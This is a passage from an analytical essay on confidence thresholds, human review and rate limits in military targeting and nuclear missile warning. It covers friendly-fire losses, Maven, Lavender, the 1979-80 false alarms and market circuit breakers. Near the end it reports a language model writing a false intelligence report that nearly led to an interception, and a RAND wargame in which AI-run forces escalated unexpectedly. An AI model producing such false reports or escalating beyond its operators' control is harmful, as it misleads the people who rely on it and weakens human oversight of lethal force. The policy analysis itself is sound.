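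The statement did not identify the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that unnamed people familiar with the episode suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and that ground-based missiles were no longer the leading theory. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot should first query an aircraft's IFF and, without a friendly reply, identify it by eye.

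That procedure is a confidence gate carried out by a person, who responds to a weak result by using a better sensor instead of firing. The former pilot also inferred from the crews' survival that small heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind. If so, the attacker was probably close enough to check visually. No public finding establishes whether the attacker skipped that check, lacked time for it or looked and misidentified the jets.

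The second loss was an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports the military's first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The phrase reveals little about the cause, since the Pentagon announced the same day that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" in its official terminology, according to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted* (2026).

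The F-16's pilot ejected and is in good condition. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, notes that it is unclear whether anything struck the jet, and the full investigation continues. Neither the Kuwait nor the Hormuz loss is yet evidence for or against tying decision speed to confidence.

The confirmed facts fit a pattern. Both losses, like the *Gettysburg* shootdown, came during or soon after enemy missile and drone attacks. Friendly fire happens where there is fighting, so the pattern proves little by itself. But an attack also raises the share of tracks that are hostile, and crews may keep assuming the higher rate after the attackers have gone and their own aircraft are flying home.

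### Maven and the school at Minab

A headquarters choosing buildings to strike has far more targets to judge, but faces none of these countdowns. The US military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs turn it into targets. In Defense Department testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) reported a fourfold rise in users and said the department had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East. The law and policy site Just Security describes the 1,000 targets of Epic Fury's first day as ten times what the military could process before Maven, and raises the question of how much scrutiny each could have received.

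During those opening strikes, a bomb or missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that American forces hit the school because of a targeting mistake. Democratic lawmakers then wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target.

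No public finding answers those questions. According to Just Security, nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. The site cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, and says the Pentagon had yet to complete its investigation publicly. The strike shows the harm a targeting error can do at this pace, but the established facts don't show that a machine caused the error.

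Outdated intelligence is nevertheless a good example of an error that a confidence score can miss. Suppose that analysts correctly listed 1,000 buildings as military sites ten years ago, and that 1% of such buildings change use each year. The chance that any one entry is now wrong is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

About 96 of the 1,000 entries are then out of date. A model that compares a new satellite picture with the file may report 99% confidence that this is the listed building, and it may be right. But that figure measures only how well the picture matches the file, and the people inside may no longer be soldiers. A gate could lower its confidence as the time since the last verification grows, and send old entries back to an analyst however well the picture matches.

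If the reporting about bypassed warnings is correct, though, someone had already recorded the doubt at Minab, and another warning would have been just as easy to bypass. A gate would have helped only by blocking approval until someone had resolved the question with newer evidence. There is normally time for that when the target is a fixed site, and the law on precautions also supports checking first.

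### Human approval, and the dispute over Lavender

The Pentagon's usual answer to such worries is that a person approves every strike. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, as confident that there is a human in the loop. But Oliverio reports that witnesses at the Washington hearing in September 2026 told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions in which AI plays a part. *Gettysburg* supports their point, since a human in the loop with false beliefs about the sensors still shot down a friendly jet.

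The hearing appears to be the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses including representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The documents submitted for its record include a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. The investigation draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza.

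Lavender reportedly rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, and the number rose or fell as the army changed the threshold score. The army reportedly approved wide use of the list after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found about 10% to be wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

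The Israel Defense Forces rejected this description, saying they do not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. They called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack, and said analysts must independently examine each target to make sure it complies with international law. The 10% and 20-second figures come from the officers' testimony, and the army has not published its own error rate.

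If both figures are right, an error rate of 10% across 37,000 people would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, although the rate in the sample may not hold for the whole list or for the people the army actually attacked. Reviewing everyone at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, but would remove few of the errors. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked men who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and checking the target's sex would not catch these mistakes.

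A gate based on the rating would have given officers more time to review people near the threshold. That might have helped when the evidence was weak, such as a few ambiguous contacts. It would have helped less with a man carrying a militant's old phone, because the phone's history could give him a high rating. The sample check had measured the system's overall error rate, but officers could not use it to identify which names on the list were mistakes.

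### Doubtful cases and confident errors

A confidence gate can stop an error only if the system's confidence falls below the threshold and the review that follows catches the mistake. Suppose a staff has 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of them wrong. The system gives 200 targets low confidence scores, including 30 of the wrong ones, and careful review catches two-thirds of the errors among them. The gate removes 20 errors and leaves 30. If most of the errors come from an old database that the score doesn't account for, perhaps only 9 of the 50 fall among the low-confidence targets. The same review then removes 6 errors and leaves 44, of which 41 were never reviewed.

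On *Gettysburg*, the failure came at the second step. The label "unknown" had marked the jets as doubtful, but the people who resolved the doubt relied on false beliefs about IFF and about where their own aircraft were. The remedy for that kind of failure is to give the reviewer a better source of evidence. In the Tornado case, the failure seems to have come at the first step, because the crew that fired received a definite label and had no reason to question it. More time for doubtful tracks would not have helped, because the system did not treat the Tornado as doubtful.

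Because a system can be wrong even when its confidence is high, some checks need to apply regardless of the confidence score. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for its first five years, require commanders to verify every AI-generated target with a source other than AI. At 15 minutes per target, a list of 1,000 would take 250 hours, or about ten analysts on duty at all times for a day. A headquarters could staff that. But the check would miss an outdated entry if the analyst consulted the same old file, so the law would need to require a source independent of both the database and the AI.

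The bill exempts missile defence, where a 15-minute check is impossible. The exemption makes sense on timing, but it means the check does not cover the type of system that shot down the Tornado. Air defences need their extra checks built in beforehand, through realistic base rates, automatic alerts when sensors fail and up-to-date information about friendly aircraft.

If staff can't spend even 15 minutes on each target, they can thoroughly check a random sample of the cases in which the system is confident. If 5% of those cases are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). They have to check the sample before the strikes, and someone needs the authority to stop the rest of the list if the sample contains more errors than the confidence scores predict. According to the officers' account of Lavender, the army checked a sample first, found that one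 case in ten was wrong, and went ahead.

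## How missile warning grades confidence against the clock

In American nuclear missile warning, officers already grade their confidence that an attack is under way, and the grade determines whether the alarm goes further. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes the sequence for a Russian missile that takes about half an hour to arrive. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer and later, according to the National Security Archive (2019), the most persistent critic of launching on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land.

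| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
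| 10 to 17 | The president decides |
| 17 to 22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends any launch order, which crews then verify |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The grade comes from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces. Medium confidence is enough to alert the president, although only satellites have detected anything at that point. The president has 7 minutes left to decide if the radars confirm the attack at 10 minutes, but only 2 if they confirm it at 15.

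The threshold for alerting the president can be low because officers can cancel a conference call. Unlike Wald's sequential test, the warning process prepares a response while it gathers evidence.

Officers assign the grades by judgement, and nobody can check their calibration. There have been no real attacks from which to learn whether "high" means 90% or 99%. The record shows only how often the system raises false alarms. Some attacks might also produce no warning. Blair expects cruise missiles launched from stealthy submarines near the coast to escape detection throughout their flight.

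### Two kinds of sensor and what the second one costs

A satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, while a radar tracks the missile itself. The warning system uses both because the satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a real launch, and other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like one in infrared, according to Senators Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

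Radars and infrared satellites make different mistakes. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). The moon does not look like a rocket's exhaust to an infrared satellite, and glare from the sun, which can fool a satellite, does not return a radar echo. Agreement between a radar and a satellite is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between two satellites. The military calls the requirement that both kinds of sensor agree "dual phenomenology."

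Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, modelled how long it takes to gather this evidence. The first satellite report takes about 2 minutes and a computer evaluation another 30 seconds. The second kind of sensor then takes 3 to 7 minutes more, depending on the missile's path, so confirmation comes between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. NORAD's commander needs about 30 seconds to assess the result, and carrying out a launch order takes 3 to 6 minutes. The rest is the president's:

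| Confirmation by radar | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| After 5.5 minutes | 18 to 21 minutes to decide | 0 to 3 minutes to decide |
| After 9.5 minutes | 14 to 17 minutes to decide | None |

There is time to wait for the second sensor when a missile is launched from land, but waiting can use up all the available time when it is launched from a submarine. Marsh concludes that the president might then have to decide on a low-confidence assessment. Blair's later timeline puts radar confirmation of land-based missiles at 10 to 15 minutes, so even land-based missiles leave less time than Marsh's model suggests.

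In Marsh's account, "low" confidence means that one kind of sensor has reported a threat and "high" means that two have. Blair's timeline allows high confidence at four minutes, before the radars have detected anything. Either the meaning of the grade has changed or officers can now reach high confidence from satellites alone, perhaps because several satellites observe the same launch from different angles.

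### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

During the Cold War, officers evaluated warnings in three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference when a sensor report was ambiguous. If a threat seemed possible, senior commanders joined them in a threat assessment conference. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have added the president. Marsh's figures for 1977 to 1983 show 999 display conferences on possible threats, six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

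Three false alarms tested these procedures hardest:

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False display | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | 2 submarine missiles, then 200, and later 2,020 land-based missiles | 2,000 land-based missiles |
| Source | Test data in the live system | A faulty chip | The same fault |
| Time until the alarm or alert ended | 6 to 8 minutes | About 33 minutes | 17 minutes |
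| Already set in motion | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Bomber crews started engines, and another airborne command post took off | Bomber crews started engines |

The November alarm began when a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memorandum, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. Officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between when the test data appeared and when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

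Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later described being woken by phone calls about a missile attack, which the National Security Archive's 2012 account links to this alarm. He was told first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The story comes second-hand from a memoir by Robert Gates, and its numbers differ from those in Brown's account. But Brzezinski believed the president would have three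 to seven minutes to decide, so eight minutes of doubt could have used up all of that time.

A faulty 46-cent chip in the communications equipment caused the June alarms. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual.

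The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes what happened on 3 June. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, told its crews to start their engines within two minutes, even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy and crews can switch their engines off. Duty officers realised from the start that the alarm was probably false. Six minutes in, the command's screens added 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screens showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

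Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered a standing procedure under which Pacific Command prepared its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. As with the Patriot launchers in 2003, people set off an action they did not intend, because the procedure tied it to a step in the process rather than to the evidence.

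Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced the alarm. A software trap installed after the first incident failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command started its engines again, but about two minutes after the first display appeared, NORAD reported no confidence in the displays. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers kept this alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference.

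### What settled the doubt, and what changed

Officers resolved all three alarms by comparing the processed warning with the sensors' own readings. On 3 June they also noticed that the command posts' screens showed different numbers and that the supposed attack followed no logical pattern. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that the satellites' most important function has been to assure policymakers that nobody has launched missiles. This assurance is only as reliable as the sensors. In the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the crew misread the lack of a response from a faulty IFF system. In November 1979, the lack of any launch detection was informative because the satellites and their data links were working.

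The command posts could make the comparison because they received data directly from the satellites and from the radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles. Data from the other radars reached them only through NORAD. They therefore had one direct source on land-based missiles and two on submarine-launched missiles.

After the June alarms, Strategic Air Command's duty officers had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, appears to make the rule stricter by having the bomber force wait for medium or high confidence from NORAD, or for direct data. Even a precaution that crews could reverse now depended on the confidence grade. The change reduced false alerts but left bombers less time to escape.

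NORAD also stopped sending test messages that looked like attack reports, and installed a display of what it was transmitting. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that these changes should prevent the same errors. Other faults were still possible, however. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that after four months of work, investigators could not reproduce the fault behind the November alarm and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it.

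Hart and Goldwater were satisfied that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They worried more about whether the staff could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data, since some confusion continued even after officers knew the alarm was false. Brown similarly feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Requiring more confidence before acting does not solve either problem.

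The senators also wanted the people who judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from those who commanded the response. Blair describes a less clear division in 2019, in which Strategic Command now helps grade the threat, may start the emergency conference itself, and briefs the president on nuclear options.

### Alarms that a second sensor may not settle

Two other incidents led to threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon reported a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning. He wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Two days later, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was still undetermined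 and that a falling Soviet space object now looked less likely. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit.

On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines near the Kuril Islands fired four missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the predicted path of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor could have confirmed that this missile existed, but to show that it was harmless, the sensor would have had to predict the landing point more accurately.

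### How much protection the second sensor gives

Marsh used the six threat assessment conferences to estimate the risk of accidental war. She treated all six as false alarms, including the one about real Soviet missiles, and took the rate to be one a year. A president who launched on an unconfirmed alarm might therefore start a war by accident after an average of one year. Marsh calls this a lower bound, because an alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

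If the president waits for two kinds of sensor to agree, a mistaken warning requires a second false alarm to begin while the first is still active. For land-based missiles, Marsh allowed 27 minutes for the second alarm to begin, so that the two would overlap for at least 3 minutes of a 30-minute flight. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is 27 in 525,600, or about once in 19,467 years.

That figure assumes the two sensors' errors are independent. If 1 false alarm in 100 came from a fault that affected both kinds of report, the wait would fall to about 100 years. Such a fault is plausible because sensor reports pass through shared equipment. The chip produced false reports of both submarine-launched and land-based missiles, and the November test data simulated a whole attack. In both cases the direct sensor feeds revealed the error, so the reports have to stay independent until they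 reach the officer's screen.

The base rate matters too. Suppose that a real attack would always trigger both sensors and that one comes on average every 1,000 years in peacetime, but that in a severe crisis the rate rises to one every 10 years. The probability that an alarm is real would then be:

| Evidence behind the alarm | Peacetime | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of sensor | 0.1% | 9% |
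| Two kinds, with independent errors | 95% | 99.9% |
| Two kinds, with 1 false alarm in 100 affecting both | 9% | 91% |

These attack rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But the table shows why officers could reasonably doubt a display of 2,000 missiles on a quiet night and why the same display would be more dangerous in a crisis. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension.

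### Why theatre warning accepts more false reports

The same satellites also warn troops of shorter-range missiles in a theatre, a region such as the Middle East where forces are operating. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that sets different standards for strategic and theatre warning. Strategic warning must be timely and "unambiguous", while theatre commanders adopted "assured" warning, which prioritizes the fastest possible report and accepts more false ones. Later orders may have replaced the instruction, though Space Operations Command (2022) still requires its units to supply "unambiguous" data.

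The difference comes from flight times and what people do with the warning. Theatre missiles arrive sooner, and the main response is to take cover. If a needless run to a shelter is a thousandth as bad as an attack without warning, commanders should sound the alarm whenever an attack is more than about 0.1% likely. The trade-off changes if a theatre warning leads a battery to fire, because a false alarm can then kill someone, as when the false missile report in 2003 led to a Navy pilot's death.

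For a nuclear launch the ratio is reversed, because acting on a false alarm would do more harm than waiting through a real attack. If a mistaken launch would be a thousand times as bad as losing the land-based missiles, the president should launch on warning only if an attack is more than 99.9% likely. In the invented peacetime example, even warnings from two independent sensors don't make an attack that likely. Waiting also leaves some means of response. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first warheads have exploded.

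Under the theatre rules, failing to report a valid missile is a "mission failure". After a false report, the operator sends a cancellation and tells users by voice. In peacetime an operator has to take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing a button twice, but a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis or war. The looser rule makes sense if real missiles are more common then, although a crisis is also when a false report could do the most harm.

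"Unambiguous" is a poor standard for strategic warning because it specifies no testable error rate. According to the instruction, designers can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them. Hayes calls it often misleading, "if not delusional", to base decisions on the idea that information will be unambiguous. The instruction also rates a sensor system green if it covers as little as 75% of the threat area, and a lack of reports from the uncovered part doesn't show whether there has been a launch.

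The two kinds of warning also share satellites and a control station, so one fault can affect both. The instruction's list of errors includes classifying a theatre missile as a strategic event, or the reverse, which would apply the wrong standard to the missile.

### What AI could change

There is little public evidence about AI in American missile warning. Hayes, writing in July 2026, assumes that various AI applications now supplement the system but describes none. He also says there are no current public figures for how many events the staff detect and dismiss each day.

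The workload has grown. According to Hayes, operators who run the warning satellites at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado see 6 to 20 missile launches on a quiet shift, but hundreds a day in wars such as the present one with Iran. Three hundred a day is about one every five minutes. AI could help by sorting these launches and flagging those that don't fit a known pattern.

Grading confidence in a nuclear attack warning is harder for AI, because engineers have no real examples for training or calibrating a model and would have to use missile tests and simulations. The data behind the November 1979 false alarm came from a simulated attack, so a model trained on similar simulations might well have classified it as genuine with high confidence.

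An AI model that combined satellite and radar data would also add a point where one fault could affect both. In 1980, the sensors' readings appeared on the same boards as the false missile counts, so officers could compare the two. If a screen showed only the model's combined grade, officers would lose that check.

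## What delay costs and which errors it contains

Missile-warning officers can examine each serious alarm because such alarms are rare. A busy headquarters makes so many decisions that some will be wrong, so its designers also have to ask how many wrong actions will follow before somebody notices and stops them. Containment means keeping that number small. A simple model multiplies three quantities:

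wrong actions = decisions per hour × error rate × hours until someone stops the error

If a staff makes 600 decisions an hour, gets 1% of them wrong and takes 30 minutes to notice, it will take 600 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3 wrong actions in that time. This calculation suits errors whose source people can switch off, such as an outdated database. The delay has to include the time needed to give the order to stop, which was almost five minutes in the *Gettysburg* shootdown.

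Now suppose that the least certain 10% of cases contain 60% of the errors, and that a confidence gate sends those cases to reviewers. In half an hour the system acts immediately on 270 decisions, of which 1.2 are wrong on average, and delays 30, which contain the other 1.8 errors. If reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors in the delayed cases, 0.6 get through, and the total number of errors falls from 3 to 1.8.

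Noticing errors sooner can work just as well as delaying decisions. Cutting the time to notice an error from 30 minutes to 12, with no delay to decisions, would reduce the original 3 wrong actions to 1.2.

### The price of waiting

Delay costs little when the target is a building and a lot when it is about to move. Suppose the 600 decisions concern mobile missile launchers that stay in one place for 45 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The share that escapes during a review is:

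share lost = 1 − e^(−delay / 45)

Over the same half hour, with 297 real targets among the 300 decisions, the losses are:

| Review time per case | Share of reviewed targets lost | Real targets lost if only the doubtful 10% wait | Real targets lost if every case waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4% | 1 | 13 |
| 20 minutes | 36% | 10 | 107 |

If reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors they see, reviewing everything prevents 2 wrong strikes and the gate prevents 1.2. With 20-minute reviews, universal review prevents 0.8 more wrong strikes than the gate but lets about 97 more launchers escape. This is the best argument for a gate over universal review.

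The gate's 20-minute reviews still lose 10 launchers to prevent 1.2 wrong strikes, which is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is more than about eight times as bad as a lost launcher. Commanders might well accept that ratio when the wrong target could be a school bus, but perhaps not when each launcher is about to fire on a city.

### Why a gate also needs limits

The gate does not stop confident errors caused by a shared fault. Suppose a bad software update makes 20% of the fast decisions wrong and gives them all high confidence. In 30 minutes, the system takes 54 wrong actions without delay, while the gate still delays 30 other decisions.

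Limits on the number of actions work even if every confidence figure is wrong:

| Control on fast actions | Average wrong actions before the staff find the fault |
|---|---|
| None, fault noticed after 30 minutes | 54 |
| At most 120 actions an hour, fault noticed after 30 minutes | 12 |
| A stop after every 20 actions until reviewers have checked all 20 | 4 |
| A stop after every 20 actions until reviewers have checked 5 of them | 6 |

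With the stops, the harm no longer depends on how long the fault would otherwise go unnoticed. But the stops require reviewers. At 540 fast actions an hour and 45 seconds per check, checking every action takes seven reviewers, while checking 5 in every 20 takes two. The reviewers also need evidence unaffected by the bad update.

The limit of 120 an hour would also hold back 420 confident decisions every hour. A limit set just above the normal pace would hold back far fewer, but it would catch only faults that cause a surge of activity. A fixed limit could be fatal to a ship, because a battery that stops firing after 20 interceptors cannot shoot down the twenty-first missile. Limits, like fallbacks, therefore have to vary by class of target. A navy might set none for sea-skimming missiles but allow only one shot at an unidentified aircraft before a person has to renew permission.

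### What stock exchanges learned

Stock markets have more experience than militaries in stopping fast machines. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes and recovered it in less than an hour. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts that Scharre's book *Army of None* used this "flash crash" to illustrate how automated forces might escalate a war before people could intervene.

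American regulators reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A fund's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders began passing the contracts among themselves, at one point trading 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The program used volume as a sign of willing buyers, but much of the volume came from other machines reacting to its own sales.

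The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in other securities made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values.

The United States now has two kinds of halts in stock trading. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops all stock trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each stock also has a price band set around its average price over the past five minutes. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses that stock for five minutes. None of these rules depends on how confident any trader is.

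Evidence on the halts is mixed. A working group led by the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the four market-wide halts of March 2020 had calmed trading without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the halts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a halt makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the trigger, because traders hurry to sell before the market closes. China's experience in January 2016 fits that model. A new rule there paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it.

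Stopping only part of a system can also disrupt the parts still running. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual securities nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying stocks had stopped trading. A military network could have a similar problem if it paused one battery while others depended on that battery's radar.

### Rivals at war have no exchange

A financial exchange can halt a crash because it receives every order, can stop all traders at the same moment and can undo some of the damage afterwards. Two opposing navies share no such institution, and a sinking cannot be undone. A navy that halts its weapons alone is exposed to the other, whereas a trader in a halted market is safe from new trades.

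The limits that brokers place on their own orders are a better model for a military, because a country can impose similar caps on its own weapons without anyone else's consent. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer requests, and the firm lost over $460 million. A confidence threshold would probably not have helped, since the software was following its instructions and there was no uncertainty for a threshold to detect. A cap on the firm's total position would have stopped the orders early.

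Communication is the nearest substitute for a common halt between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It lets leaders agree to stop, but they have to reach agreement faster than their weapons act.

### The case for machine speed

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that human approval will become a bottleneck in high-intensity war. A late approval makes the decisions that depend on it more out of date, so delays accumulate. They expect overloaded staff to improvise by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without scrutiny or changing the system's settings so that the machine decides more on its own. People would then only appear to be in control. Their argument is based on psychology and supported by an Israeli officer's account of spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target.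 It does not include a measured comparison of fast and slow forces.

The strongest numbers on this side come from computer security. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first observed attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. A defender who needs two days to approve a repair is now usually too late. The article is more cautious about lethal force, where it says the evidence needed to trust most autonomous systems does not yet exist.

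It also points out that a reviewer who can't verify a recommendation adds delay without adding safety. A confidence gate partly addresses this by giving reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. In the example above, the gate reduces their work from 300 cases to 30.

Evidence from ground combat is thinner. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to pit an American company against a Russian one. Remotely operated vehicles had disadvantages relative to fully autonomous or crewed ones, which the enemy could easily exploit. That counts against relying on a distant operator, but the rules allowed jamming, so the result does not isolate the effect of decision speed. The experiment included only two games, and the designers' rules determined how well each vehicle could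 perform.

### The case for time to reconsider

Those who worry about speed point out that machines accelerate detection much more than understanding. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, cites China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Sensors could count the ships and aircraft, but governments still had to judge whether they were seeing a political signal, coercion or preparation for war. Leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to interpret an event, so a faster warning can lead to action before anyone knows what it means.

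Advocates of speed often cite the American strategist John Boyd, who described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that Boyd gave most weight to orienting, or making sense of what one observes, though many readers took his lesson to be that the faster loop wins. Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who found that tightly linked systems leave people less time to recover when one part fails.

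In the best-known example, a Soviet satellite warning system reported an American missile attack in 1983, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that automation bias could lead a future officer in his position to trust the machine. This one lucky case shows how much a single decision can matter, but not how often extra time leads to a better decision.

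*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A person supervised the model throughout. A cargo ship usually takes days to reach port, so a delay to check the report against its original sources would probably have done little harm.

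A faster decision by one side can also leave the other side less time to decide. Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar whom Keating interviewed, imagines an American long-range missile that fails on its way to a target in China. An AI system might reassign the target to a submarine just off the coast. This would be efficient, but Chinese officers would have seconds instead of minutes to decide whether the new missile was nuclear. A model that includes only American delays and errors omits this risk.

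### Wargames with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a game by the research organisation RAND that both sides of the debate can cite. In the game, China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four had autonomous weapons. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article gives the sequence of moves. China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. Chinese submarines then sank an uncrewed cargo ship, and China shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

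RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage, and that the first deaths changed the game. In the published sequence of events, however, the turning points look more like the result of misunderstanding than of speed. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and people apparently chose to sink the submarine.

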